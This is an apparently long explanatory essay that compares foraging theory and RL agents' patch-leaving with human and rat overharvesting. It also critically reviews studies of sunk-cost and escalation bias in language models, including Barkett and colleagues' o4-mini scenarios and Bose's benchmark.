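The average itself depends on when the agent leaves, so the two have to be solved for together. Suppose the reward on step n in a patch is exp(−0.01n), which starts at 1 and falls by about 1 percent a step, and the trip to a fresh patch takes T steps. After n steps the agent has collected 100(1 − exp(−0.01n)). Its average over the whole cycle of staying and travelling is

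100(1 − exp(−0.01n)) / (n + T)

Setting this equal to the current reward, exp(−0.01n), and writing x for 0.01n gives

exp(x) = x + 1 + 0.01T

Solving the equation numerically gives x ≈ 0.86 for T = 50, or a stay of about 86 steps, and x ≈ 1.15 for T = 100, or about 115 steps. These numbers do not come from a published study. The agent should therefore stay longer when the next patch is further away. It should also leave patches that are far from empty, since the reward after 86 steps is still 42 percent of its starting value.

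Leaving too early reduces an agent's average reward more than leaving too late. With T = 50, an agent that leaves 50 steps early loses 17 percent of its average reward, while one that leaves 50 steps late loses 6 percent and one that leaves 16 steps late loses less than 1 percent. An agent that cannot time its exits precisely does best to aim a little late, and correcting a small overstay would increase a learning algorithm's reward only slightly.

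### Twelve agents and two patches

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues compared trained agents with this optimum. Their agents moved around a flat, simulated 3D world, 32 metres on each side, with two half-spheres as patches. Each step inside a patch gave a reward that began at 1/30 and shrank as exp(−0.01n), the same decay rate as in the calculation above. The patch darkened from white to black as it was depleted, so the agent could see how much reward it still gave. Entering one patch restored the other to its full reward.

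Wispinski and colleagues trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors, for 120 million steps each. The agents had a recurrent network and learned with MPO, a model-free algorithm, which learns from rewards without building a model to predict what the world will do next. During training, the distance to the patches varied between 5 and 12 metres from one episode to the next. The researchers then tested each agent in 50 episodes at each distance of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres.

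The agents learned to leave patches well before they were empty. On average, they left after 121.7 steps and took 57.7 steps to reach the other patch. The theorem requires longer stays when patches are farther apart, and the agents stayed 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre of distance. But they left 15.8 steps later than the optimum on average (standard error 2.7).

This figure probably understates how much the agents overstay. Wispinski and colleagues placed each optimum at the step where the patch's reward fell to the average the agent had earned. Overstaying lowers that average, so the patch takes longer to reach it and the calculated optimum comes too late. For example, if the trip takes 50 steps and an agent stays for 200, it earns an average of 0.346 per step. The patch's reward falls to that level at step 106, although the true optimum is step 86. For a trip of 57.7 steps, the equation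 gives a best stay of about 91 steps, roughly 30 fewer than the agents' average stay.

### What discounting does to the best stay

An agent that discounts later rewards will stay in a patch longer than the marginal value theorem prescribes, which can look like attachment even when there is none. The theorem counts every reward equally, whenever it comes. A discounting agent gives less weight to rewards in a fresh patch because it must travel before collecting them, so it earns more discounted reward by staying longer.

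Writing δ for −ln γ, where γ is the discount factor, and V for the discounted value of arriving at a fresh patch, the best moment to leave is when

exp(−0.01n) = δ · exp(−δT) · V

The left side is the reward from one more step in the patch. The right side is what the agent loses by putting off the next patch by one step. V depends on how long the agent stays in each future patch:

V = [1 − exp(−(0.01 + δ)n)] / [(0.01 + δ)(1 − exp(−δ(n + T)))]

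Solving the two equations together gives these best stays, in steps:

| Trip to the next patch | No discounting | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 86 | 96 | 109 |
| 100 steps | 115 | 137 | 166 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and perfectly accurate values would overstay by 23 steps on the shorter trip and by 51 on the longer one.

Wispinski and colleagues made a similar correction by simulation. At each point in a patch, they simulated staying one more step and leaving at once, followed each choice with 5,000 steps of alternating stays and trips, and compared the discounted rewards. Against this corrected optimum, the agents overstayed by an average of only 0.9 steps, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.74). The agents that discounted least also came closest to the uncorrected optimum. Each 0.001 increase in the discount factor went with about 2.8 fewer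 steps of overstaying, but this estimate is rough because there were three agents at each factor.

The average of 0.9 combines errors in opposite directions. Even after the correction, the agents stayed too long at 6 and 8 metres and left too early at 12. They responded to distance, but less strongly than a discounting agent should, because the best stay rises faster with the length of the trip when rewards are discounted. A general reluctance to leave would have made them stay too long at 12 metres as well.

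When an agent discounts future reward, a designer who wants the most total reward loses some of it. The loss comes from the objective the designer gave the agent, and it would be the same if the agent had spent nothing to reach the patch.

### The trip already made

The response to distance could, however, hide a sunk-cost effect. Agents that had walked further to reach a patch stayed in it longer, as would a person trying to make a long journey worthwhile. The journey is a sunk cost once the agent arrives, and the marginal value theorem justifies a longer stay only because the next journey will also be long. Wispinski and colleagues kept the distance between patches fixed within each episode, so the previous journey was always as long as the next one, and the result can't separate the two explanations.

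Varying the trip to a patch independently of the trip to the next one would settle whether sunk costs affect how long an agent stays. The agent could be assigned at random to travel either 20 or 80 steps to reach a patch, while the trip to the next one always took 50. An undiscounted agent that understood this arrangement would leave after 86 steps in both cases, so a longer stay after the 80-step trip would be a sunk-cost effect. Because the agent could not select itself into the long trips, Ott and colleagues' objection to the waiting experiments would not apply.

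The network's activity gives some evidence of how the agents decided to leave. One theory of foraging holds that an animal accumulates evidence for leaving until it reaches a threshold. Recordings from the cingulate cortex of monkeys fit this theory, with activity rising during a stay and rising faster when the monkey is going to leave early. Wispinski and colleagues analysed 3,790 patch visits by one agent and found units in its recurrent layer that showed the same pattern. For 19 consecutive steps soon after the agent entered a patch, activity in the unit they present in detail rose faster on visits that ended early.

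When the patches were further apart, the unit's activity rose by a larger total amount before the agent left, as if the threshold were higher, but it did not rise more slowly. In the monkeys, both the threshold and the rate of rise changed. Neither the agents nor the animals are necessarily using an accumulator, and the speed at which the unit's activity rose was only weakly correlated with leaving time (−0.12 at step 20). If the agent does use such a signal, spending longer in a patch pushes it towards leaving, whereas a sunk-cost bias would push it towards staying.

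### Average reward as the price of time

An agent can avoid the distortion from discounting if it charges itself for time directly. In average-reward reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a running estimate, ρ, of the reward it earns per step, and subtracts it from every reward it receives. The value of an action is then the expected sum

(r₀ − ρ) + (r₁ − ρ) + (r₂ − ρ) + …

Every step costs ρ, however the agent uses it, so ρ is the shadow price of a step.

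In the example above, with a trip of 50 steps, the best possible ρ is 0.424. An agent that stays in the patch for 86 steps collects 57.7. Subtracting ρ for each of those steps removes 36.5 and leaves 21.2, which equals ρ times the 50 steps of travel. An 87th step in the patch would bring in slightly less than ρ, so the agent leaves, as the marginal value theorem requires.

The agent's initial estimate of ρ does not need to be right. Suppose the agent begins by staying 200 steps in each patch, earns 0.346 per step and uses that as its estimate. It will now leave at step 106. This raises its average to 0.419, so it next leaves at step 87, and then at 86. A real agent's estimate would be noisier and would lag behind when conditions changed. An agent that had just come from a rich region would overestimate ρ for a while and leave too early. Wispinski and colleagues suggest average-reward methods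 as a next step but did not train agents with them.

Some evidence suggests that people use a rule of this kind. In Constantino and Daw's *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (2015), people chose between harvesting a virtual tree that gave fewer apples each time and waiting to reach a new tree. The value of time changed between blocks of the experiment, and people adjusted when they left. Constantino and Daw compared two accounts of how people learned to do this. In the first, a person averages past rewards and leaves when the tree's yield drops below the average. In the second, temporal-difference learning, which is the standard method in reinforcement learning, a person learns a separate value for each action by correcting prediction errors. The averaging rule explained individual choices better.

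Harhen and Bornstein (2022), in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning*, write the averaging rule as

ρ ← ρ + [1 − (1 − α)^τ] · (r/τ − ρ)

where r is the latest reward, τ is the time it took to get and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the person learns. The exponent gives a long delay more weight than a short one, so a slow journey lowers the price of time by more than one poor harvest does.

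The average reward rate is enough to decide when to leave only if there is always a fresh patch to go to. An agent with a few particular places to return to also needs to consider what each of them holds now. In *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021) gave people a limited number of sites that refilled at different speeds. When people could choose where to go next, they visited the fast-refilling sites more often, left sites while the rewards there were still high, and collected more reward overall. The model that best explained their decisions to leave used both the average reward rate and what they knew about the other sites. An AI agent with three unfinished leads is closer to this situation than to the one Charnov described, where the supply of patches is endless.

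### Why people and rats overstay

People and many other animals adjust how long they stay in the direction the theorem requires, but they usually leave too late, which biologists call overharvesting. People seem to track the average reward, so either some other part of their decision is wrong or the theorem omits something.

In *Mechanisms of overharvesting in patch foraging*, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2017) tested four explanations for why rats stay too long in a depleting patch, using eight rats. A rat might dislike leaving. It might value large rewards less than in proportion to their size, so that a full patch seems less of an improvement over a depleted one. It might discount later rewards. Or it might ignore part of the waiting time after each reward, which would make its current patch seem to yield rewards faster than it does.

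The rats pressed a lever for sugar water and received less each time. They could poke their noses into a port at the back of the chamber to start the journey to a full patch. They stayed longer when the journey took 30 seconds rather than 10, and left sooner when the patch ran down faster. In both experiments they stayed too long, and all four explanations could account for this, although some fitted the details better than others.

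Two further experiments changed things that should not matter under the marginal value theorem. In one, Kane and colleagues doubled both the size of the rewards and the delays, which left every reward rate unchanged, and the rats stayed for more harvests. In the other, they moved three seconds of waiting from after the reward to before it, and the rats left earlier. Only the explanation based on ignored waiting time fitted both results. If it is right, the rats misjudged how much time each reward took, and attachment to the patch explains little of their behavior.

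The question remains open, because a later paper, *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, favours quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which every delayed reward loses a fixed share of its value in addition to the ordinary loss for each unit of delay. That model explained how the same rats behaved both when foraging in patches and when choosing between small rewards soon and larger ones later.

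The idea that rats dislike leaving is the closest of the four to a sunk-cost effect. But Kane and colleagues modelled this dislike as a constant penalty, equally large after one harvest and after ten, whereas the sunk-cost penalty in Kleinberg and colleagues' model grows with what the agent has spent. The two ideas are easy to confuse. Harhen and Bornstein list sunk costs among the proposed causes of overharvesting, citing the same two rat studies that Kane and colleagues cite for an aversion to leaving.

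Random variation in choices may also contribute. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, a reanalysis of three existing data sets, attributes the spread in leaving times to randomness in the decision to leave. The earlier calculation showed that an animal with imprecise timing does better to err toward leaving late. The same could be true of Wispinski and colleagues' agents, which drew their movements at random from a learned distribution.

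Harhen and Bornstein's explanation is that people do not yet know what kind of environment they are in. Their participants dug for gems on a series of planets. The first dig gave about 100 gems, and each later dig gave a fraction of the previous one, about 0.2 on poor planets, 0.5 on neutral ones and 0.8 on rich ones. Leaving meant a 15-second wait. The next planet had an 80 percent chance of being the same type, and nobody told the participants any of this.

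In the model, a person sorts planets into types while playing and uses the type to predict the next dig. The less certain the person is about the type, the more the model discounts the value of leaving. Suppose the last dig on a neutral planet gave 40 gems, so the next should give 20, and the time a dig takes is worth 25 gems elsewhere. A person who is sure of the planet's type leaves. If uncertainty discounts the value of leaving by 30 percent, it falls to 17.5 gems and the person digs again. Harhen and Bornstein call this rational because heavier discounting limits the damage from being wrong about the environment.

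Several results fit the model. The 116 participants in the analysis overstayed on poor and neutral planets but not on rich ones. They overstayed less in the last two blocks than in the first two, which a fixed aversion to leaving would not predict. On poor and neutral planets, they also overstayed more just after the type had changed, when they had most reason to be uncertain. The model fitted 64 percent of participants better than temporal-difference learning or the averaging rule did. (Simulated players using the averaging rule left too early on average, because they applied one rate of decline to all planets and so underestimated the rich ones.)

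Harhen and Bornstein recruited 176 people and excluded 60, including 36 whose average stays were unusually long or short. Because the study measures how long people stay, these 36 exclusions could change how common or severe overstaying appears. The word "rational" also applies to only part of the model, since someone with perfect knowledge of the planets would still earn more by leaving earlier.

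### Agents with a world model

A person who predicts the next dig uses a model of the environment, and an artificial agent can do the same. Model-based reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the result of each action, and the agent can learn from these predictions as well as from real experience. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) claim in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this ability to anticipate is what brings an agent's behavior close to what the marginal value theorem prescribes.

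Fonseca and colleagues adapted a two-dimensional game in which the agent sees a small picture of its surroundings and collects reward in two patches. The reward decays at the same rate as in the 3D task, and a patch darkens as it runs down. The patches lie 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, and the agent moves one square per step. By the equation above, the best stays are about 24, 30, 35 and 40 steps, respectively. They trained one model-based algorithm (DreamerV2) and two model-free ones (PPO and R2D2) for 1.5 million steps, with three runs of each. They then tested the best policies in 25 runs at each distance.

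DreamerV2 compresses each picture into a compact internal state. From a starting state, it predicts the next 15 steps of states, rewards, actions and values, and it trains its policy on these imagined sequences. To inspect the predictions, Fonseca and colleagues extended them to 50 steps and turned them back into pictures. The pictures showed the layout of the patches and the patch darkening as the agent used it up. Predicted values were high in states where the patch still had plenty of reward and low in states where the agent could not see the other patch.

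The model-based agent's average stay was close to the optimum at all four distances between patches. At three distances the optimum lay within one quartile of the agent's median, and at three the agent tended to stay slightly too long. It also took direct routes between patches, while PPO wandered and earned less. PPO stayed so long that the optimum fell outside the middle half of its results at every distance. Its average stay was longest where the patches were closest together, where it should have been shortest. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task.

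Discounting explains little of this difference, because the trips were short. DreamerV2 had a discount factor of 0.995, which lengthens the best stay from 40 steps to 41 when patches are 9 squares apart. Fonseca and colleagues do not give PPO's factor, but even at 0.99 the best stay would be only 43 steps. Wandering explains more, because the benchmark is for an agent that walks straight to the next patch. If PPO took 50 steps to travel 9 squares, its best stay would be 86 steps, so part of its overstaying may have been a sensible response to its slow travel. But PPO wandered most when the patches were furthest apart and stayed longest when they were closest, so it also failed to adapt to distance.

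The study does not establish that the world model caused the difference in results. The algorithms differ in many other ways, and Fonseca and colleagues did not tune any of their settings. They report an initial reward of 30, citing the 3D study, which used 1/30. If the 30 is not a misprint, PPO was learning from rewards 900 times as large as those in the 3D study, whereas DreamerV2 compressed its rewards to between −1 and 1. A fairer test would compare the same agent with and without its world model.

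A world model is also not necessary. The agents in the 3D task had none, and they came close to the discounted optimum after 80 times as many training steps. The two studies suggest that a world model can make the trade-off quicker to learn. The benefit may also depend on the distance between patches. An imagined sequence of 15 steps can include leaving a patch, crossing 9 squares and starting on the next one. In the 3D task, where the average trip took 58 steps, a 15-step sequence would end before the agent arrived, and the agent would have to rely on its learned values for everything after that.

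### Language models as foragers

Foraging research has so far used language models in other ways. *LLM-Foraging* (2026) describes a swarm of robots that gather resources and carry them to a central zone. At three points in the routine, a language model on each robot picks from a fixed list of actions, which includes returning to the last site, following a trail marked by other robots, and searching somewhere new. The choice between returning and searching somewhere new is close to the decision about when to leave a patch. Judging it against the marginal value theorem requires knowing how fast each site runs down and how long a new search takes.

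Other researchers treat memory as the shrinking source. A person asked to name animals may list pets until more become hard to think of, then switch to farm animals. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) looks for signs of this kind of search in the models' internal activity.

Few if any published tests examine whether a language model leaves a declining source of reward at the right time. Such a test would not be hard to build. The agent could query a document collection in which useful results become rarer at a known rate, and spend a set number of tokens to open a new collection. If it values its tokens correctly, it should make more queries in the current collection when the next one takes more tokens to open. The number of tokens it spent to open the current one should make no difference, and an experimenter could vary the two amounts independently.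 The task would also need to be disguised, because a model that recognised the textbook problem might apply the formula there and still stay too long in its ordinary work.

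## Written investment scenarios put to language models

Researchers have tested language models for sunk-cost bias mainly with written stories, which are much easier to set up than a foraging task. In a typical story, somebody has already spent money on a project, and the model has to decide what should happen next.

### How a scenario test works

A researcher could adapt Arkes and Blumer's aircraft question by telling a language model that a company has spent $9 million on a new product and needs another $1 million to finish it, then asking whether to continue or stop. A control version leaves out the $9 million but is otherwise the same. Because the model's answers are partly random, the researcher runs each version many times and compares how often the model chooses to continue. If it does so in 60 of 100 trials with the $9 million mentioned and 40 of 100 without it, the effect is 20 percentage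 points.

The adapted question has the same weakness as the original. Only the company that has spent $9 million has a nearly finished product, so a model could reasonably choose to continue more often in that version even if it ignored the $9 million.

Other researchers follow Staw and vary who made the original decision instead of the amount spent, so they test escalation of commitment rather than the sunk-cost effect.

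### The model as an executive

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran four studies of escalation, totaling 6,500 trials, on OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The first study closely follows Staw's experiment, with the model as the executive. The model reads ten years of company figures, gives the first $10 million to either Consumer Products or Industrial Products, and splits another $20 million after seeing good or bad results. In the comparison condition, the model plays a new executive whose predecessor made the first choice. Each combination of condition and result had 500 trials.

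| Who chose the division | Results since then | Average new money for that division |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Bad | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Bad | $5.18 million |
| The model | Good | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Good | $14.19 million |

The model gave a failing division about a quarter of the money, and slightly less when it had chosen the division itself, which is the opposite of escalation. Staw's students gave their own failing division about $13 million, while the model gave its own 23 percent on average and never more than $8 million. Like the Polish participants in the 2021 replication, the model favored whichever division was doing better.

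The gap between $4.65 million and $5.18 million is statistically clear but hard to interpret, because the two conditions differ in more than who made the first choice. Staw had his students write their names on each page to make them feel responsible. Barkett and colleagues instead warned the model that senior management was watching the executive's performance and that the executive's job depended on sound judgment. This warning might make a model more willing to cut a failing division's funding. The researchers also picked the predecessor's division at random, while the model picked its own from the company figures, so any preference it had for one division would affect the comparison.

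Barkett and colleagues call the model's behavior "rational divestment", which is a stronger claim than the data support. As in Staw's experiment, the figures do not show which division would earn more from the next dollar, and the amount already spent never varies.

### The model as an adviser

In the second study, a vice-president made the first investment and now asks the model for advice on the next $20 million. The vice-president plans to put it either into the same division or into the other one. Barkett and colleagues report how often the model gave its support, again with 500 trials per row:

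| Results of the first investment | Vice-president's plan | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Same division | 5.6% |
| Good | Other division | 85.8% |
| Bad | Same division | 0% |
| Bad | Other division | 12.6% |

When a division had done well, the model seems to have approved moving away from it in most trials and almost never approved investing more in it. This is strange because the same model gave successful divisions more than 70 percent of the money in the first study.

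The scoring may explain part of this. Barkett and colleagues describe the score in some places as support for the vice-president's plan and in others as support for escalation, which are opposites when the plan is to switch divisions. If a high score means that the model favored the original division, three of the four figures make sense. The model would have defended a successful division against a plan to leave it and rarely favored a failing one, whatever the plan was. Only the 5.6 percent figure would still be hard to explain. If a high score means agreement with the plan, the model also refused to back seven out of eight plans to leave a failing division, which is hard to reconcile with the first study.

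Under both interpretations, the zero means that in 500 trials the model never endorsed a plan to put more money into a failing division.

### Two models deciding together

In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money. In every trial, the first investment had gone badly. In 249 trials, one copy played a vice-president with sole power to decide and the other an assistant who could only advise. In the remaining 251, the two were peers who decided jointly. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 46.2 percent of the hierarchical pairs and 99.2 percent of the peer pairs.

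The results behind the 99.2 percent escalation rate for peers are inconsistent. The paper gives the average share of money that went to Consumer Products as 0.462 for hierarchical pairs, 0.992 for peers and 0.487 overall, but the first two figures imply an overall average of about 0.73. They are also identical to the two escalation rates, so one column of the results may repeat the other. The paper never defines escalation for this study, so it is unclear what a pair had to do to count. If the 99.2 percent rate is correct, it is remarkable, because the model working alone never gave its failing division more than 40 percent of the money. It would also be bad news for developers who have agents discuss a plan in the hope that they will correct each other.

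The labels for escalation and non-escalation may even be swapped. Barkett and colleagues write that, if hierarchy made no difference, they would expect about 68 cases of escalation in each condition. But they count 364 cases in 500 trials, which would make the expected number about 182. Sixty-eight is half of 136, the number of trials that did not count as escalation. If the researchers swapped the two categories, the peers escalated in only 0.8 percent of trials and the hierarchical pairs in 53.8 percent. The peers would then match the first study, although the hierarchical pairs would not. The significance test gives the same value either way, so it can't be used to tell which labelling is correct.

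The paper's discussion is inconsistent on this point. It counts the third study among those in which the model decided rationally, then warns of near-universal escalation among peers. Unless the raw data are checked, the study is reasonable evidence that the two arrangements led to different decisions, but poor evidence about which one produces escalation.

### A character with a stake in the failing division

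For the fourth study, Barkett and colleagues wrote a much more personal scenario. The model plays a vice-president of finance who has championed one division for over two decades. That division is in long decline, while another is gaining momentum. The vice-president's stock options depend on the declining division, and he or she also faces a divorce, a child's college tuition and possible job loss. The model must divide $50 million between the two divisions. Across 2,000 trials, it gave the declining one an average of 68.95 percent, or about $34.5 million.

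Barkett and colleagues present this as strong escalation, but the study has no control condition. They compare the average allocation with an even split, though nothing in the story makes an even split the unbiased choice. The story also combines many pressures, so the result cannot show which of them mattered.

The stock options alone could explain a preference for the declining division, which would make it a conflict of interest rather than a sunk-cost error. Suppose each million dollars invested adds $0.8 million to the value of the declining division or $1.5 million to the value of the growing one, and the character's options pay 1 percent of any rise in the declining division's value. The company does best if all the money goes to the growing division, but the character earns $8,000 for every million that goes to the declining one and nothing for the rest. A newcomer who received the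 same options yesterday would have the same incentive, despite having no past investment to protect.

Role-play is another possible explanation. The researchers told the model to become this character and to weigh the choice as a leader confronting sunk costs and thinking about reputation and legacy. A model that follows these instructions well will describe what such a person would probably do, which may differ from what it would recommend without the role.

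The model also seems to have given one of two stock answers in almost all of the 2,000 trials. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61 percent, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60 percent. If almost every answer were one of these two values, in the proportions that Barkett and colleagues report for the ranges containing them, the average would be about 69 percent, which is what they found. The significance test treats the answers as 2,000 independent decisions, so it greatly overstates the evidence.

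Two more versions of the story would help separate the explanations. In one, the character's stock options would depend on the growing division, but the twenty years of support would stay the same. In the other, the character would hold the original options but have no history with either division. If the model favored the division tied to the options in both versions, self-interest would be the better explanation. If its choices followed the history instead, the model would be showing attachment to a past commitment, either its own tendency or one it attributes to the character.

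### Named, blind and invented versions

A language model's training data probably includes accounts of the classic sunk-cost experiments, with what people did and why economists consider it a mistake. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) introduces a benchmark, PsyAgentBench, to measure how much this familiarity matters. Each experiment has a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content. The model's instructions either identify the psychological effect under study (the "named" condition) or present the task as routine work (the "blind" condition). Bose also gave the model a one-sentence personality, either warm and cooperative or skeptical and independent, or no personality at all, which makes twelve combinations, or cells.

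Bose ran the sunk-cost test on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in twelve cells of 160 trials each. The test measured how much more often the model continued a project when the story mentioned earlier investment. The difference was exactly zero in nine cells. In the other three, all with the skeptical personality, it was 0.6, −1.3 and −1.9 percentage points, or one to three answers out of 160. Bose's comparison figure for people is about 35 points.

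Naming an experiment can greatly change how gpt-oss-120B behaves. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing several others give it. With no assigned personality, the model never conformed in the blind condition but conformed in 83.3 percent of trials in the named, textbook condition. In some of these trials it stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer. The framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses, rose from 2 points to 62 in the textbook version when Bose named it.

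Naming the sunk-cost effect had no similar result. One possible reason is that textbooks describe conformity as something people do, but teach sunk costs as something to ignore. A model that recognized both experiments might therefore imitate the human subjects in the conformity experiment and follow the textbook advice in the sunk-cost one. Bose did not test this, and suggests instead that the model may lack the motives behind the human effect, such as pride and anticipated regret, but acknowledges that a behavioral experiment cannot establish this.

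The null result is weaker evidence against a sunk-cost bias than it appears. In Bose's stories, continuing has poor prospects and stopping is explicitly described as more cost-effective. A moderately biased model could therefore stop every time in both versions, which would also give a difference of zero. For example, if a project has used up $10 million and stopping is better by $6 million, a model with λ below 0.6 in Kleinberg and colleagues' formula gives the same answer as an unbiased one.

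Each version also uses a single fixed scenario, so the 160 trials show that the model answers that scenario very consistently but provide much less evidence about how it would answer others.

Another of Bose's experiments supports the role-play explanation of Barkett and colleagues' fourth study, in which the model's character had a whole biography. Bose tested whether the model would agree to a costly request more often after receiving a favor. The answer depended almost entirely on the one-sentence personality the model was given. The warm character always agreed and the skeptical one almost never did, with or without the favor. Bose concludes that such an experiment measures the personality rather than the effect being tested.

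### Broader sets of bias tests

Bose's result agrees with a larger study by Pagliaro (2026), who used a measure called the Bias Strength Index to compare eleven biases in eight models. By Bose's account, Pagliaro found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in all eight. Pagliaro also distinguished uncertainty due to the limited number of trials from uncertainty due to the prompt's wording. For most of the biases, wording was the larger source.

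An experiment that uses a single story cannot show how much the result depends on the wording, however often the researcher repeats it. Suppose a researcher writes five versions of a sunk-cost story, runs each one thousands of times, and finds effects of 0, 2, 3, 15 and 30 points. The average is 10 points, and with so many trials the sampling error is only about 1 point, so the effect looks certain. But the effects vary so much across the five wordings that the standard error across them is almost 6 points, and a sixth wording could easily show no effect.

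In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues made the widest comparison of models, testing 20 of them for 30 biases. They wrote a pair of templates for each bias and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 management situations, which gave 1,000 tests per bias. Their results therefore depend less on any one story, although the same model wrote all the details.

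The escalation test describes a past decision, gives evidence that it was a mistake, and asks the model to rate how strongly it intends to change the decision, from 0 to 100 percent. In one version the model made the decision, and in the other an independent person did. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. GPT-4o scored an average of 0.12, which is about the score it would get by answering 50 percent for another person's decision and 44 percent for its own. This effect is weak compared with the same model's scores of 0.60 for anchoring (adjusting an estimate towards an irrelevant number) and 0.48 for framing.

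The test may also understate escalation, because a manager often has less authority to reverse a colleague's decision than their own. A model that took this into account would report a lower intention to change the colleague's decision. Like Barkett and colleagues' first study, the test does not vary the amount spent.

Two other tests in the set deal more directly with past losses. In the first, the model owns one asset that has risen in value and one that has fallen, and must choose which to sell. Human investors tend to sell the winner and keep the loser, which psychologists call the disposition effect. GPT-4o scored −0.84, a strong preference for selling the loser. This fits o4-mini's readiness to take money away from a failing division. Neither result proves that the model judges future prospects correctly, since a past fall in price is not by itself a reason to sell.

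The other test concerns mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently depending on the category it belongs to. In one version, the model has made an investment and lost it irrevocably, and must decide whether to make it again. In the other, it has lost the same amount in an unrelated way and must decide whether to make the investment for the first time. Both versions leave it with the same money and the same choice. GPT-4o scored 0.74, so its answers differed greatly between the two. If a positive score follows the human pattern here, the model was less willing to pay for something it had already paid for once. Past spending would then have discouraged further spending instead of encouraging it. The difference could also be reasonable, because losing an investment in a business story may be a sign that a second one would go the same way.

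### CogBias and attempts to reduce bias

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an attempt to reduce judgment biases on Malberg and colleagues' tests. They write that Malberg and colleagues found language models recommending that failing projects continue when a prompt mentions sunk costs, even where expected value favors stopping. Malberg and colleagues report no such finding. None of their 30 tests compares a failing project with and without a mention of sunk costs, and their escalation test does not give expected values. Huang and colleagues also list base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy among the 30 biases, but the tests cover neither. *CogBias* is therefore not a reliable source for the claim that language models commit the sunk-cost fallacy.

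Huang and colleagues' own measurements do not supply the missing evidence. They gave three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B) 100 pairs of prompts from each of the 30 tests and grouped all the tests as "judgment" biases. They classed an answer as biased if it moved by more than 10 percentage points between the two versions. This rule suits the escalation test but not all of the others. In Malberg and colleagues' test of the planning fallacy, for example, the second version adds that similar projects ran late, and a model shows the bias if it does not change its estimate. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, a model that sensibly allowed more time would count as biased.

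One of the two ways they tried to reduce bias was an instruction to think carefully and decide only on objective facts and expected outcomes. It lowered accuracy by 4.4 percent on the judgment tests, where an answer counts as accurate if it matches the answer to the control version. Within those tests, it reduced framing effects but made mental accounting worse. The instruction worked well against the models' habit of choosing the first option in a list.

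The second method, activation steering, changes the model's internal state while it runs. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Huang and colleagues recorded the activations for prompts that encouraged a bias and for matching prompts that discouraged it, and took the average difference, v. They then subtracted a multiple of this difference from the activations, h, as the model worked:

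h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. At the best settings, steering reduced the judgment bias score by an average of 27.9 percent across Llama and Qwen. Llama's scores on 25 other benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point, but Qwen's fell by 19.0 points, which would make it much worse for most purposes.

There is little reason to think this removed a sunk-cost bias. The prompts that define v for judgment concern whether similar past cases are a reliable guide to future performance, and do not mention money already spent. Steering in a random direction also reduced the bias score, and the learned directions did better by only 1.6 percent. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in a general way.

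A simpler remedy for a sunk cost in a written question is to leave out the past spending, as researchers do in a control version, while keeping any information it gave about the remaining work.

### Why the results conflict

The tests seem to disagree about whether language models escalate, but they compare different things.

| Test | Difference between the versions | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
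| Barkett and colleagues, executive | Who made the first choice | Slightly less money for the model's own failing division |
| Barkett and colleagues, personal story | No second version | 69% of the money for the declining division |
| Bose, sunk cost | Whether the story mentions past spending | No effect |
| Malberg and colleagues, escalation | Who made the past decision | Weak escalation in GPT-4o |

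Only Bose's test in this table varies past spending, so the large figure from the personal story does not contradict Bose's zeros. The first and last rows do conflict, since both vary who made the decision but show effects in opposite directions. Both effects are small, and the tests used different models and wording.

Models' recognition of the experiment could also affect the results. Barkett and colleagues set the first investment in 1967 and the second in 1972, and kept Staw's two divisions and sums of money. A model trained on accounts of the experiment could identify it from these details. Familiar content made a large difference in Bose's conformity test. When Bose named the experiment and gave Llama 3.3 70B the warm personality, the model conformed in 46.2 percent of trials on the textbook task but only 3.8 percent on the invented one. A researcher who had used only the textbook task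 would have reported a substantial effect. Recognition of Staw's experiment could bias results in either direction, because a model might reproduce the published result or avoid the well-known mistake.

Results from one model are also a poor guide to others. When models had no assigned personality, naming Asch's experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity to 83.3 percent on the textbook task but left two Llama models below 1 percent. Barkett and colleagues' results all come from o4-mini, and Bose's sunk-cost results all come from gpt-oss-120B. Both models date from 2025, so neither set of results shows how current models behave.

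A better scenario would vary only the past spending. For example, a company has spent either $2 million or $8 million on a project. In both versions, finishing it costs another $3 million and has a 40 percent chance of bringing in $10 million, so continuing is worth $1 million on average. The same staff could instead work on another project worth $2 million. The scenario also needs a reason for the difference in spending that is unrelated to the project's future costs or returns, such as a temporary rise in equipment prices that has since ended.

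An unbiased model switches in both versions, while a model with a λ of 0.3 switches after spending $2 million and stays after spending $8 million. A model with a general tendency to finish what it starts would be equally likely to stay in both. The researcher would need to run many such stories, with different wording and invented details, on several models.

### From a written choice to an agent's own budget

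Scenario tests are most informative when the model's actual job is to give a written answer. For example, a manager might ask a model whether to fund a failing project. This is close to the situation in Barkett and colleagues' second study, so the finding that the model did not endorse reinvestment is directly relevant.

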